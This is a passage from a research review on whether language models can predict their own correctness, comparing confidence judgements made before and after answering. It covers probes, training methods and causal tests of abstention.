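Yax and colleagues compared each forecast only with the results of the model that made it. As with P(IK), a good score could therefore come largely from predicting which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026) argue in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that the forecasts models give when asked reflect little beyond this general difficulty. By "individuated" they mean specific to one model. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for yes-or-no forecasts on six sets of questions. The set closest to factual recall was SQuAD, a reading test that they turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages.

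They first looked for a common pattern in the replies. Suppose one model says "yes" to the 80 easiest of 100 questions and another only to the 40 easiest. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.41. Yet they rank the questions in the same order and differ only in how easy a question must be before they say "yes". Moran and Whiting therefore assume that each model *i* has a hidden confidence score $Z_{iq}$ for each question *q* and a threshold $\tau_i$ of its own:

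$$\text{model } i \text{ says yes to question } q \quad\text{when}\quad Z_{iq} > \tau_i$$

They used each pair of models' yes and no replies to estimate the correlation between the models' hidden scores. This is called the tetrachoric correlation, and in the example it is 1. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scales that could explain all the correlations. A single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden scores on SQuAD, while MMLU-Pro and a set of legal questions needed three or four scales. The replies on mathematics and code did not fit the method's assumptions, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

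A single dominant scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because models that know mostly the same facts would make similar forecasts even if each judged itself perfectly. The models did mostly get the same SQuAD questions right, and one scale also accounted for about 68% of the variation in their correctness.

If models have self-knowledge, then when one predicts that it will answer a question correctly and another predicts that it won't, the first should be more likely to get it right. This should also hold for two models with the same overall accuracy. Without that condition, a weak model that always predicts failure would appear to have excellent self-knowledge when paired with a strong model that always predicts success.

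Moran and Whiting measured how well differences in confidence match differences in performance using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The average on SQuAD was 0.037, and this small effect disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems the effect remained, but only between models trained to reason and models that were not. The reasoning models often solved the problem before giving their forecast.

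The models' shared sense of difficulty roughly predicted their performance. On SQuAD, the correlation between the confidence and performance scales was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. Some fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to predict.

They also asked GPT-4o for its forecast 20 times per SQuAD question and used the share of "yes" replies as a score. This score predicted GPT-4o's own results with an AUROC of 0.73, while the average forecast of all the models reached 0.75. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.62 and 0.75. But averaging over many models cancels out a lot of noise, so the average could be more accurate than a model's own forecast even if that forecast contained some private information.

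The main comparison used only one yes or no per question, which hides any difference between a confident "yes" and a hesitant one. It also tested only what models say when asked, so it can't rule out that their activations contain more information about their accuracy, or that training could get them to report it. A forecast based on a question's general difficulty is still useful to someone deciding when to look up an answer instead of relying on a single model, but it doesn't help with choosing between two equally strong models.

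### Training with controls for shortcuts

In February, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train self-knowledge while ruling out simpler explanations for any improvement. In separate prompts, they asked a model to answer each TriviaQA question and to say whether it knew the answer. The model earned 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 1 point for a "no" whether the answer was right or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". The extra point for right answers was necessary because, when the researchers rewarded only the match between the two replies, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

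The training method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters. It scores every copy and shifts the model's parameters towards the changes that scored well. This method suits a reward that depends on two separate conversations.

The main measure, *d′*, compares how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right (the hit rate) and to questions it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate):

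$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the model outputs "yes" equally often for questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. Outputting "yes" more often for both groups doesn't by itself raise the score. For Qwen2.5 3B, *d′* rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after training, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The published percentages imply that the model output "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, compared with 71% and 31% afterward.

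Park and colleagues then checked whether the improvement depended on the format or the dataset. They used a single prompt that let the models reply "I don't know", a format the training had never used. Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong on 78% of questions, up from 60% before training. The models also improved on three other sets of factual questions. Training for better calibration had a much smaller effect on discrimination. It cut Qwen2.5 3B's ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised *d′* only to 0.41.

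A model could pass all of these tests by learning only which questions are generally hard. That would be a harder way to explain the results of the researchers' experiment with invented facts. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a set of questions about events that never happened, and it then answered about half the test questions correctly. Its *d′* for those questions was 0.20 before the self-knowledge training, which used only ordinary trivia, and 0.65 afterwards.

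General knowledge of which questions are hard can't explain much of this, because the model's success depended on which invented facts it had learned. The experiment also rules out familiarity from the original training text, but the model may have recognised questions from the lessons without checking whether it could recall the answers. Park and colleagues did not test whether one model's forecasts predict another model's results as well as its own, so general knowledge of difficulty may still explain their scores on ordinary trivia.

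### Forecasts without fine-tuning

The question-only probes in *No Answer Needed* leave the model unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained them on trivia for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only the text of the question. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
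|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |

About 160 trivia questions were enough to train probes with robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. When a model replied "I don't know" without being invited to, the probe had usually given the question a very low score, even compared with questions the model got wrong.

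The objection applies here too, because any language model's activations may reflect which cities and people are obscure. The probes beat the text classifier on cities and birth years, but that comparison can't separate this general knowledge from knowledge about the model itself.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use a method that needs no training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and calculate the probability of "yes" from the activations at every layer and at several of the prompt's last tokens. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token. For models with 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the score's AUROC was 0.65, 0.69 and 0.72 on TriviaQA, and 0.61, 0.58 and 0.63 on science questions.

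The averaging helped the 8-billion-parameter model most on trivia, where the ordinary probability of "yes" reached only 0.55. It made no difference to the smallest model. Chen and colleagues suggest using the score to decide when to retrieve documents or pass a question to a larger model. A model could achieve scores this modest by judging only how hard a question is in general, and the researchers did not compare each model's score with another model's results.

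### Predicting one model's results from another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from MMLU questions alone, both their own results and each other's. Neither model predicted its own results clearly better than the other model did. On Llama's results, the Llama forecaster was right 77.6% of the time and the Qwen forecaster 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, and a forecaster that always predicted success would have done about as well.

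Ashuach and colleagues ran a more sensitive test with probes. On complete sets of factual questions, probes usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's activations as from its own. They note that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. Evidence in one model's activations that it knows a fact is therefore usually a good sign that the other model knows it too.

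They therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In a version of the test that included a 32-billion-parameter model, each model's own activations gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher on TriviaQA than the best alternative. It was higher by a similar amount on HotpotQA and less consistently so on a third dataset. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact.

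This way of choosing questions puts the other model at a disadvantage. Whenever its activations correctly indicate that it knows the answer, they lead to the wrong prediction, because the first model must have failed. The first model's advantage may therefore be exaggerated. But the disadvantage arises only if a model's activations contain information about its own success in particular, so the result is still evidence against the strongest form of the objection. On factual questions, models seem to have some private information about what they know, but a general sense of difficulty could explain most of what the probes predict.

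## Confidence before and after the answer, compared on the same questions

After a model answers a question, it can also judge the answer itself. If trying to answer reveals whether the model knew the fact, confidence given afterwards should be more accurate than a forecast. Earlier experiments could not settle this. In the 2023 counts, ChatGPT's checks were a weaker guide than its decisions to abstain, but the two judgements took different forms. Anthropic's P(IK) and P(True) came from models with different training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) made a closer comparison by asking seven models for a percentage both before and after they answered each question.

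### Two terms from memory research

Kale calls the first percentage a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgement of learning". In psychology, a feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they could recall an answer they have not yet recalled. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) summarises an account by the psychologists Nelson and Narens, in which this feeling comes quickly and helps a person decide whether to start searching their memory. If nothing comes to mind, what remains of the feeling helps them decide whether to keep searching. Once they have a possible answer, a separate confidence judgement determines whether they give it or keep searching.

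The feeling can be useful because it lets people abandon hopeless searches early. But *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that a familiar cue can affect the feeling even when familiarity is a poor guide to whether recall will succeed. The experiments with familiar names suggested that language models may have a similar weakness.

"Judgement of learning" is a less suitable name for confidence in an answer already given, because psychologists use it for people's predictions, while studying, of how well they will remember the material later. Confidence after answering is closer to the separate judgement in Nelson and Narens's account, and Kale offers "judgement of learning" only as an analogy.

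### How Kale collected the two percentages

The study covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions come from nine public datasets, three for each domain (factual recall, logic and mathematics). The factual recall datasets are TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The logic datasets contain riddles and common-sense questions, and the mathematics datasets range from school word problems to competition problems. Kale reports 1,800 questions per domain in the main text but 1,800 per dataset in an appendix.

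In the first prompt, Kale told the model to briefly consider the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and what might go wrong, then output only its confidence as a percentage, without solving the problem. Kale asked for the answer in a second prompt, and in a third told the model that it had already answered and asked for the probability that its answer was correct. The two confidence prompts differ in their instructions as well as their timing. The instructions in the first also suit mathematics better than facts, since recalling a birth year involves no steps to count.

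Kale also balanced the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. This can raise a strong model's ECE. Suppose a model gets 90% of trivia questions right and always states 90% confidence. Its ECE is zero on the original questions, but 0.25 on a set where only 65% of its answers are right. Balancing doesn't distort AUROC in this way.

### A small gain on facts

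The table gives each model's results on factual recall, before and after answering.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.67 → 0.71 |

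AUROC was higher after answering than before for all seven models, by 0.04 to 0.08. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation Kale reports between runs, but seven gains in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. Calibration improved clearly only for Mistral-Nemo and Llama. Even after answering, the best AUROC was 0.71, so many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

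Claude stands out for its calibration, with a far lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Qwen3-32B, but the two models' discrimination, or how well their confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, was about the same.

The small gain makes sense if the model has done most of its recall by the end of the question. Writing down a name then gives it little new information. A strong association that led the model to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right.

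### Mathematics and logic

Mathematics should be different, because working through a problem can reveal difficulties that the question doesn't show, such as an equation with no sensible solution. Kale's results only partly support this.

| Model | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Logic: ECE | Logic: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
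| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.59 → 0.63 |

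Calibration on mathematics improved for all seven models after they answered, a more consistent result than on facts. But the large average gain in discrimination comes almost entirely from Claude, whose AUROC rose from chance level to 0.79. The other six models gained 0.02 to 0.04, slightly less than they gained on facts. The open models may be too weak at mathematics to notice their own mistakes, in which case seeing a finished solution would do little to help them judge whether it is correct. On logic, Claude's discrimination worsened after it answered.

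It is also unclear which questions produced the figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) compares the same two models on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematical questions from an online forum and 400 riddles. The July paper describes different mathematics questions and a wider choice of facts and logic problems, yet 22 of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures in the two papers agree to two decimal places. Different questions would hardly ever produce such close agreement, so the October results don't count as independent confirmation.

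The two figures that differ are both for Claude's ECE on logic after answering. In the July version, ECE improves from 0.34 before answering to 0.27 after. In the October version, it worsens from 0.34 to 0.47, and Kale concludes that writing out reasoning can create false certainty. The results for the five open models appear only in the July version, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them.

### What probes add

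For the open models, Kale also trained probes to predict whether the answer was right. The probes use the model's activations at the last token of each confidence prompt. At that point in the early prompt, the model has processed the question and the request for a percentage but has not yet responded to either.

On factual recall, the best early probes had an ECE 0.18 lower and an AUROC 0.11 higher than the percentages stated before answering. After the answer, the differences were 0.17 and 0.10. On mathematics, the early differences were only 0.01 and 0.05.

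The gain in AUROC matters more than the gain in ECE because it suggests that the activations contain information missing from the stated percentages. The early probes reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on facts, compared with an average of 0.66 for the percentages the same models stated after answering. A developer with access to activations and some graded answers can therefore learn more by probing a model before it answers than by asking it afterwards.

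Kale did not test the probes against another model's activations, so general question difficulty may explain much of their success.

### Teaching an early predictor to imitate a later one

The after-answer probe did better than the early one on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.756, but it can only be used once the model has answered. Kale therefore trained a third predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the early activations.

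The later probe, already trained on graded answers, gives each training question *i* a probability $t_i$ that the answer is right. The new predictor sees only the activations from before the answer and produces its own estimate $\hat{c}_i$. Training minimises the squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

The new predictor has the same input as an ordinary early probe, so any advantage must come from its training targets. A grade records only whether an answer was right or wrong. If a model answers two questions correctly, one easily and one by a lucky guess, both are graded 1, but the later probe might give them 0.95 and 0.6. Those values contain more information about how reliable the model is on each question.

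| AUROC | Early probe | Imitating predictor | After-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Based on these averages, the imitating predictor made up 58% of the difference between the early and later probes on facts. Kale reports 66%, perhaps from averaging the models' separate percentages. ECE also improved, from 0.161 to 0.133, while the later probe's was 0.104.

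This gain depends on the type of predictor. Kale used logistic regression for the ordinary probes and ridge regression, which can learn from graded values, for the imitating one. In a smaller test that used logistic regression for both, the imitating predictor had a worse ECE on facts (0.183) than the ordinary probe (0.156).

Kale also found that the method beat ordinary early probes with as few as 25 training examples. The method needs more data than that, however, because the later probe had already learned from the full set of graded answers. Predictors trained on some factual datasets still had an advantage on another, but they had no consistent advantage when trained on one of facts, logic or mathematics and tested on a different one.

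### An earlier comparison using activations

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, had already compared activations before and after the answer in four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a small neural network to predict, yes or no, whether the model answers a question correctly. Its input was the middle layer's activations, either at the last token of the question or averaged over the answer's tokens. Their main measure, alignment, is the share of questions on which this prediction is right.

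On Natural Questions, alignment was 69–74% before the answer and 71–75% after it. A verdict of "no" every time would have scored 68–74%, because the models got most of these questions wrong. The early network for Qwen2-7B did give "no" every time, and its alignment was 72.7%. The researchers describe the overall results as a good level of perception.

Discrimination can be calculated from the published figures for Llama3-8B. Before the answer, the network approved 34% of the questions the model got right and 11% of those it got wrong, a gap of 23 points. With the answer, it approved 41% and 12%, a gap of 29 points. The corresponding AUROCs are about 0.61 and 0.65, a gain similar to the one in Kale's stated percentages. With 10,000 training questions instead of 2,000, including the answer raised alignment by 2.5 to 3.6 points in all four models.

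Ni and colleagues also tried to catch overconfidence by asking each question in other forms. They had the model list ten possible answers, then used these to write multiple-choice versions with two, four, six and eight options. If the network's output was "yes" for the original question but "no" for all four versions, they changed the "yes" to "no". They reasoned that a model that knows an answer should stay confident when the format changes.

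For Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, the check raised the share of wrong answers that the network rejected from 86.7% to 91.5%, but lowered the share of right answers that it approved from 43% to 34%. The discrimination measure *d′*, calculated from these rates, barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95, so the verdicts became more cautious but hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile where errors are serious, but a stricter threshold might achieve much the same without the extra questions.

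### The chance of solving a question and the chance that an answer is right

A perfect forecast before the answer and a perfect check after it can give different probabilities for the same question, because the forecast estimates the chance that the model will solve the question and the check estimates the chance that one particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction.

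Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and says Canberra six times and Sydney four times. Its chance of solving the question is 60%, so a perfect forecast is 60%. Once it has answered, a perfect check gives 100% to Canberra and 0% to Sydney. In general, if the model gives answer *a* to question *x* with probability $P(a \mid x)$, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(\text{right} \mid x, a)$$

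An ideal judge's confidence before the answer is the average of its confidence after each possible answer, weighted by how often that answer occurs. Its confidence therefore rises after some answers and falls after others, but stays the same on average.

A forecast's AUROC is also limited in a way that a check's isn't, because a forecast gives every answer to the same question the same score. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 10% chance on the rest, a perfect forecast has an AUROC of at most 0.90. If it has a 60% chance on every question, a perfect forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. Kale's experiment avoided this limit by running the models at temperature zero, where a model should give the same answer every time, so the forecast was harder only because the model had not yet produced the answer.

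Finlay and colleagues argue that the two judgements need different training targets. They trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each response began with a confidence figure, continued with written reasoning and an answer, and ended with a second figure. The researchers sampled 32 responses per problem and rewarded the early figure for matching the share that were right:

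$$R_{\text{before}} = 1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \hat{q})^2, \qquad R_{\text{after}} = 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the share of the 32 responses that were right, and *c* is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The models also received rewards for right answers and for following the format.

To test the argument, the researchers swapped the two targets and measured the final confidence figure. On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, swapping raised ECE from 0.082 to 0.128 for the smaller model and from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger one. AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for both models. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the swapped targets.

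Swapping the targets probably harms the later judgement more than the forecast. As with P(IK), single right-or-wrong results still train a forecast towards the model's true success rate, although they are a noisier target than the share of 32 responses that are correct. Training a later judgement on the group's success rate is a mistake, because it teaches the model to give 60% to both Canberra and Sydney. The test can't confirm this difference, because the researchers swapped both targets together and reported only the quality of the final figure.

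One of the comparison methods trained only an after-answer confidence figure, using the success rate across a group of attempts at the question as its target rather than the correctness of the individual answer. It still ranked answers on TriviaQA better than CALIBER did, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.809 for the smaller model and 0.868 against 0.857 for the larger, although its calibration was worse. Whether a trivia answer is right seems to depend mostly on whether the model can answer that question at all, and less on which of several attempts it gives.

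### How much the answer helps

The models trained with CALIBER learned more from answering factual questions than Kale's did. The table gives their average confidence on TriviaQA.

| Model | Right answers: before → after | Wrong answers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64% → 81% | 51% → 54% |
| 30 billion parameters | 90% → 80% | 89% → 53% |

The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew from 13 points before answering to 27 after in the smaller model, and from 1 point to 27 in the larger. The larger model's gain looks especially large because its confidence before answering was close to 90% whether or not it went on to answer correctly.

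Two of the researchers' examples show how trying to recall an answer can change a model's confidence. Asked whose secretary Della Street was, the smaller model started at 20% confidence, recalled the *Perry Mason* television series while reasoning, answered correctly and ended at 90%. Asked for the founding date of a small Colombian municipality, it started at 80%, wrote that it had no date stored, guessed 1730 and ended at 30%.

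Written reasoning may explain why answering helped more here, but the evidence is mixed. When Ni and colleagues had their models reason before answering, accuracy on Natural Questions rose, but the difference between judgements made before and after answering did not grow much. CALIBER's training may matter more, because it directly rewarded the models for adjusting their confidence according to whether an answer was right.

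The smaller CALIBER model also became too confident overall. Its average confidence on TriviaQA, weighted by its 63% accuracy, rose from about 59% before answering to 71% afterwards. Under the formula, an ideal judge's average would not have changed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related fault in untrained models, which give more confidence to answers presented as their own than to the same answers presented as a user's.

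### Translated questions and local knowledge

In the October study, Kale tested whether confidence judgements made before and after answering work in Marathi, a language spoken mainly in western India. Translating the English questions had little effect on GPT-5.4's calibration. Claude's ECE on TriviaQA rose by about 0.05 for both judgements.

The models had much more trouble with local questions. Three native Marathi speakers wrote 201 factual questions based on Marathi news reports published before the models' training data ended, and other native speakers checked the grading.

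| Model | ECE: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.62 |

Before answering, GPT-5.4 could barely distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Answering reduced ECE by more than 0.12 in both models, but made almost no difference on English trivia. A likely reason is that the models were far too confident at first and became less so when they failed to produce a convincing answer. The local questions differed from the translated ones in subject, source and grading, so Kale doesn't attribute the whole decline to local knowledge.

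The model's confidence fell less after answering when it had made up a fact or misused a theorem than when it had made other kinds of mistake. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type of mistake, and in this group the model's average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. The annotators put an answer in this group only if the model had been confident, so some of the difference from other mistakes comes from how they sorted the answers.

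### When the cheaper early judgement is enough

The main advantage of an early judgement is that it can make generating an answer unnecessary. Kale estimates that a judgement after answering takes 2.3 to 2.5 times the resources of one before. The saving can be far greater when answers are long. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) timed both for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, running one problem at a time. The early estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds and the later one took about one to four minutes, or roughly 1,500 to 5,300 times as long.

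The CoCal method trains a small separate network on the activations and graded answers that a model produces during its training in mathematics. The researchers also tested this network on factual questions, although it had learned only from mathematics.

| Questions | ECE: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.124 → 0.103 | 0.785 → 0.884 |
| Factual questions | 0.268 → 0.104 | 0.650 → 0.725 |

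The gain on factual questions is larger than Kale's average for stated confidence, and the improvement in calibration is much larger. The early and late networks had different training targets, so the answer itself may not fully explain either improvement. The researchers measured waiting times only on mathematics. Factual answers are often only a few words long, so an early judgement would save much less time on factual questions.

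On short factual questions, an early judgement is usually almost as accurate as a later one, but it saves little time. On long mathematics problems it saves far more time, but for a model like Claude it may lose most of the useful signal. An early judgement is most worthwhile when it can change what happens next, for example by sending a question to a search program or a larger model before the first model spends time on it. Kale points out that if the system is going to answer anyway, a later judgement needs only one more short query.

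Kale suggests that the early judgement may already be enough for factual recall. That is reasonable when it is compared with the later judgement on TriviaQA, but GPT-5.4's early judgement, with an AUROC of 0.57, would be a poor basis for deciding which facts to look up. On the local Marathi questions its AUROC was 0.52, so a system that searched only when GPT-5.4's forecast was low would decide almost at random when to search for the facts the model was least likely to know.

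## Whether a model's confidence causes it to abstain

A model that may abstain has to make that decision itself, whereas outside software acts on the model's confidence when a system searches for documents because the model's forecast is low. The model's confidence might affect its decision to abstain, or both might depend on something else, such as how hard the question is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal link in four chat models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They measured each model's confidence on a set of questions, then gave it the same questions with the option to abstain.

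### Measuring confidence before abstention is possible

The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into a multiple-choice test. They used a smaller Gemma model to write three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the four options were two people with Japanese surnames, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

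In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 of these questions with a single digit from 1 to 4 and could not abstain. The researchers took the probability of the chosen digit as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were far too high, so they used another 1,000 questions to find a correction for each model that lowered them without changing the order of the options. They also collected stated confidence by showing the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asking it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

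Confidence measured from token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 for Gemma, 0.68 for DeepSeek, 0.70 for Qwen and 0.75 for GPT-4o. Stated confidence separated them less well for every model, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

### Adding the option to abstain

In Phase 2, the models got the same 1,000 questions with a fifth choice. The prompt stated that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and instructed the model to choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct answer.

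| Model | Right in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Right when it answered in Phase 2 | Right in Phase 1 on the questions it later declined (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

The last two columns come from the published shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's Phase 2 accuracies are slightly higher than these shares imply. The estimates in the last column also assume that each model got about the same number of the remaining questions right in both phases.

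All four models were more accurate on the questions they answered than on those they declined, but only by 7 to 13 percentage points. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions and could probably have answered about two thirds of those correctly. A model's abstention rate also depended little on how much it knew, since DeepSeek was the most accurate and abstained the most.

### The threshold model

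Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic model, which predicts the chance that a model abstains on a question:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_C\,c + \beta_D\,d$$

Here *P* is the chance of abstaining, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when *P* is 50%. The confidence *c* is the model's token-probability confidence from Phase 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty score *d* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly with the options in different orders, so a higher figure means an easier question. Setting the right side to zero and solving for *c* gives the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, which the researchers call its implicit threshold:

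$$T_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D\,d}{\beta_C}$$

For Gemma, the fitted values were $\beta_0 = 2.692$, $\beta_C = -5.575$ and $\beta_D = -0.837$, and the average of *d* was 0.66. Its threshold on a question of average difficulty is therefore

$$T_{50} = \frac{2.692 - 0.837 \times 0.66}{5.575} = 0.384$$

or about 38%. The change around this point is gradual. With the same values, Gemma should abstain on about 61% of questions at 30% confidence, 34% at 50% and 15% at 70%.

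The researchers report higher thresholds for the other models: 67.5% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the published coefficients for the version that uses only confidence give a threshold of 56%.

A fitted threshold also doesn't show that the model contains one. Any logistic curve that slopes from frequent to rare abstention crosses 50% somewhere, whatever process produced the data. The researchers also corrected the probabilities before fitting the curve, so the threshold is on their scale rather than the model's.

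### Confidence compared with difficulty and wording

To test whether something other than confidence explained the abstentions, the researchers added more predictors to their statistical model. One measured how closely the question matched text from Wikipedia, and ten others summarised the question's wording and topic. With all predictors on a common scale, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstentions as difficulty, the Wikipedia match or any one of the ten other measures. In Gemma, the effect was also clear, with a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence cutting the odds of abstaining by about 43%, but difficulty mattered too.

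Confidence predicted abstention better than anything else the researchers tried, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the statistical model predicts the same abstention rate for every question and approaches 1 if it predicts every decision correctly. For GPT-4o, it was 0.106 with confidence alone and 0.139 with all the predictors. The ten measures of wording captured only 23% of the variation in the text representations they came from, so wording may have effects that these measures missed.

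For GPT-4o, the difficulty score also measures how reliably it answers each question, because the score came from its own 20 runs with the options in different orders. A question that GPT-4o gets right in all 20 orders is one it knows well. The score had no clear effect on abstention once the statistical model included confidence, so GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence on a single order of the options more than its ability to answer reliably.

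Stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence, even though it was the worse guide to whether the answer was right. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43, and each improved the prediction of abstention. The researchers suggest that both partly reflect a richer signal inside the model.

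They found some support for this in Gemma's Phase 1 activations at the last token before the answer. A probe could recover much of both confidence measures from these activations, which also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both measures. A probe trained on correctness added nothing to this prediction, so the extra signal was not hidden information about whether the answer was right. The signal also came from processing the answer options, since activations at the end of the question contained almost no trace of either confidence measure. The researchers leave open what else, besides the measured confidence, is associated with abstention.

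### Raising and lowering confidence inside Gemma

The results from Phases 1 and 2 are correlations. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to change Gemma's confidence directly. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2, they calculated a margin, the probability of its best real option minus the probability of abstaining:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

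The researchers chose 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, all answered correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

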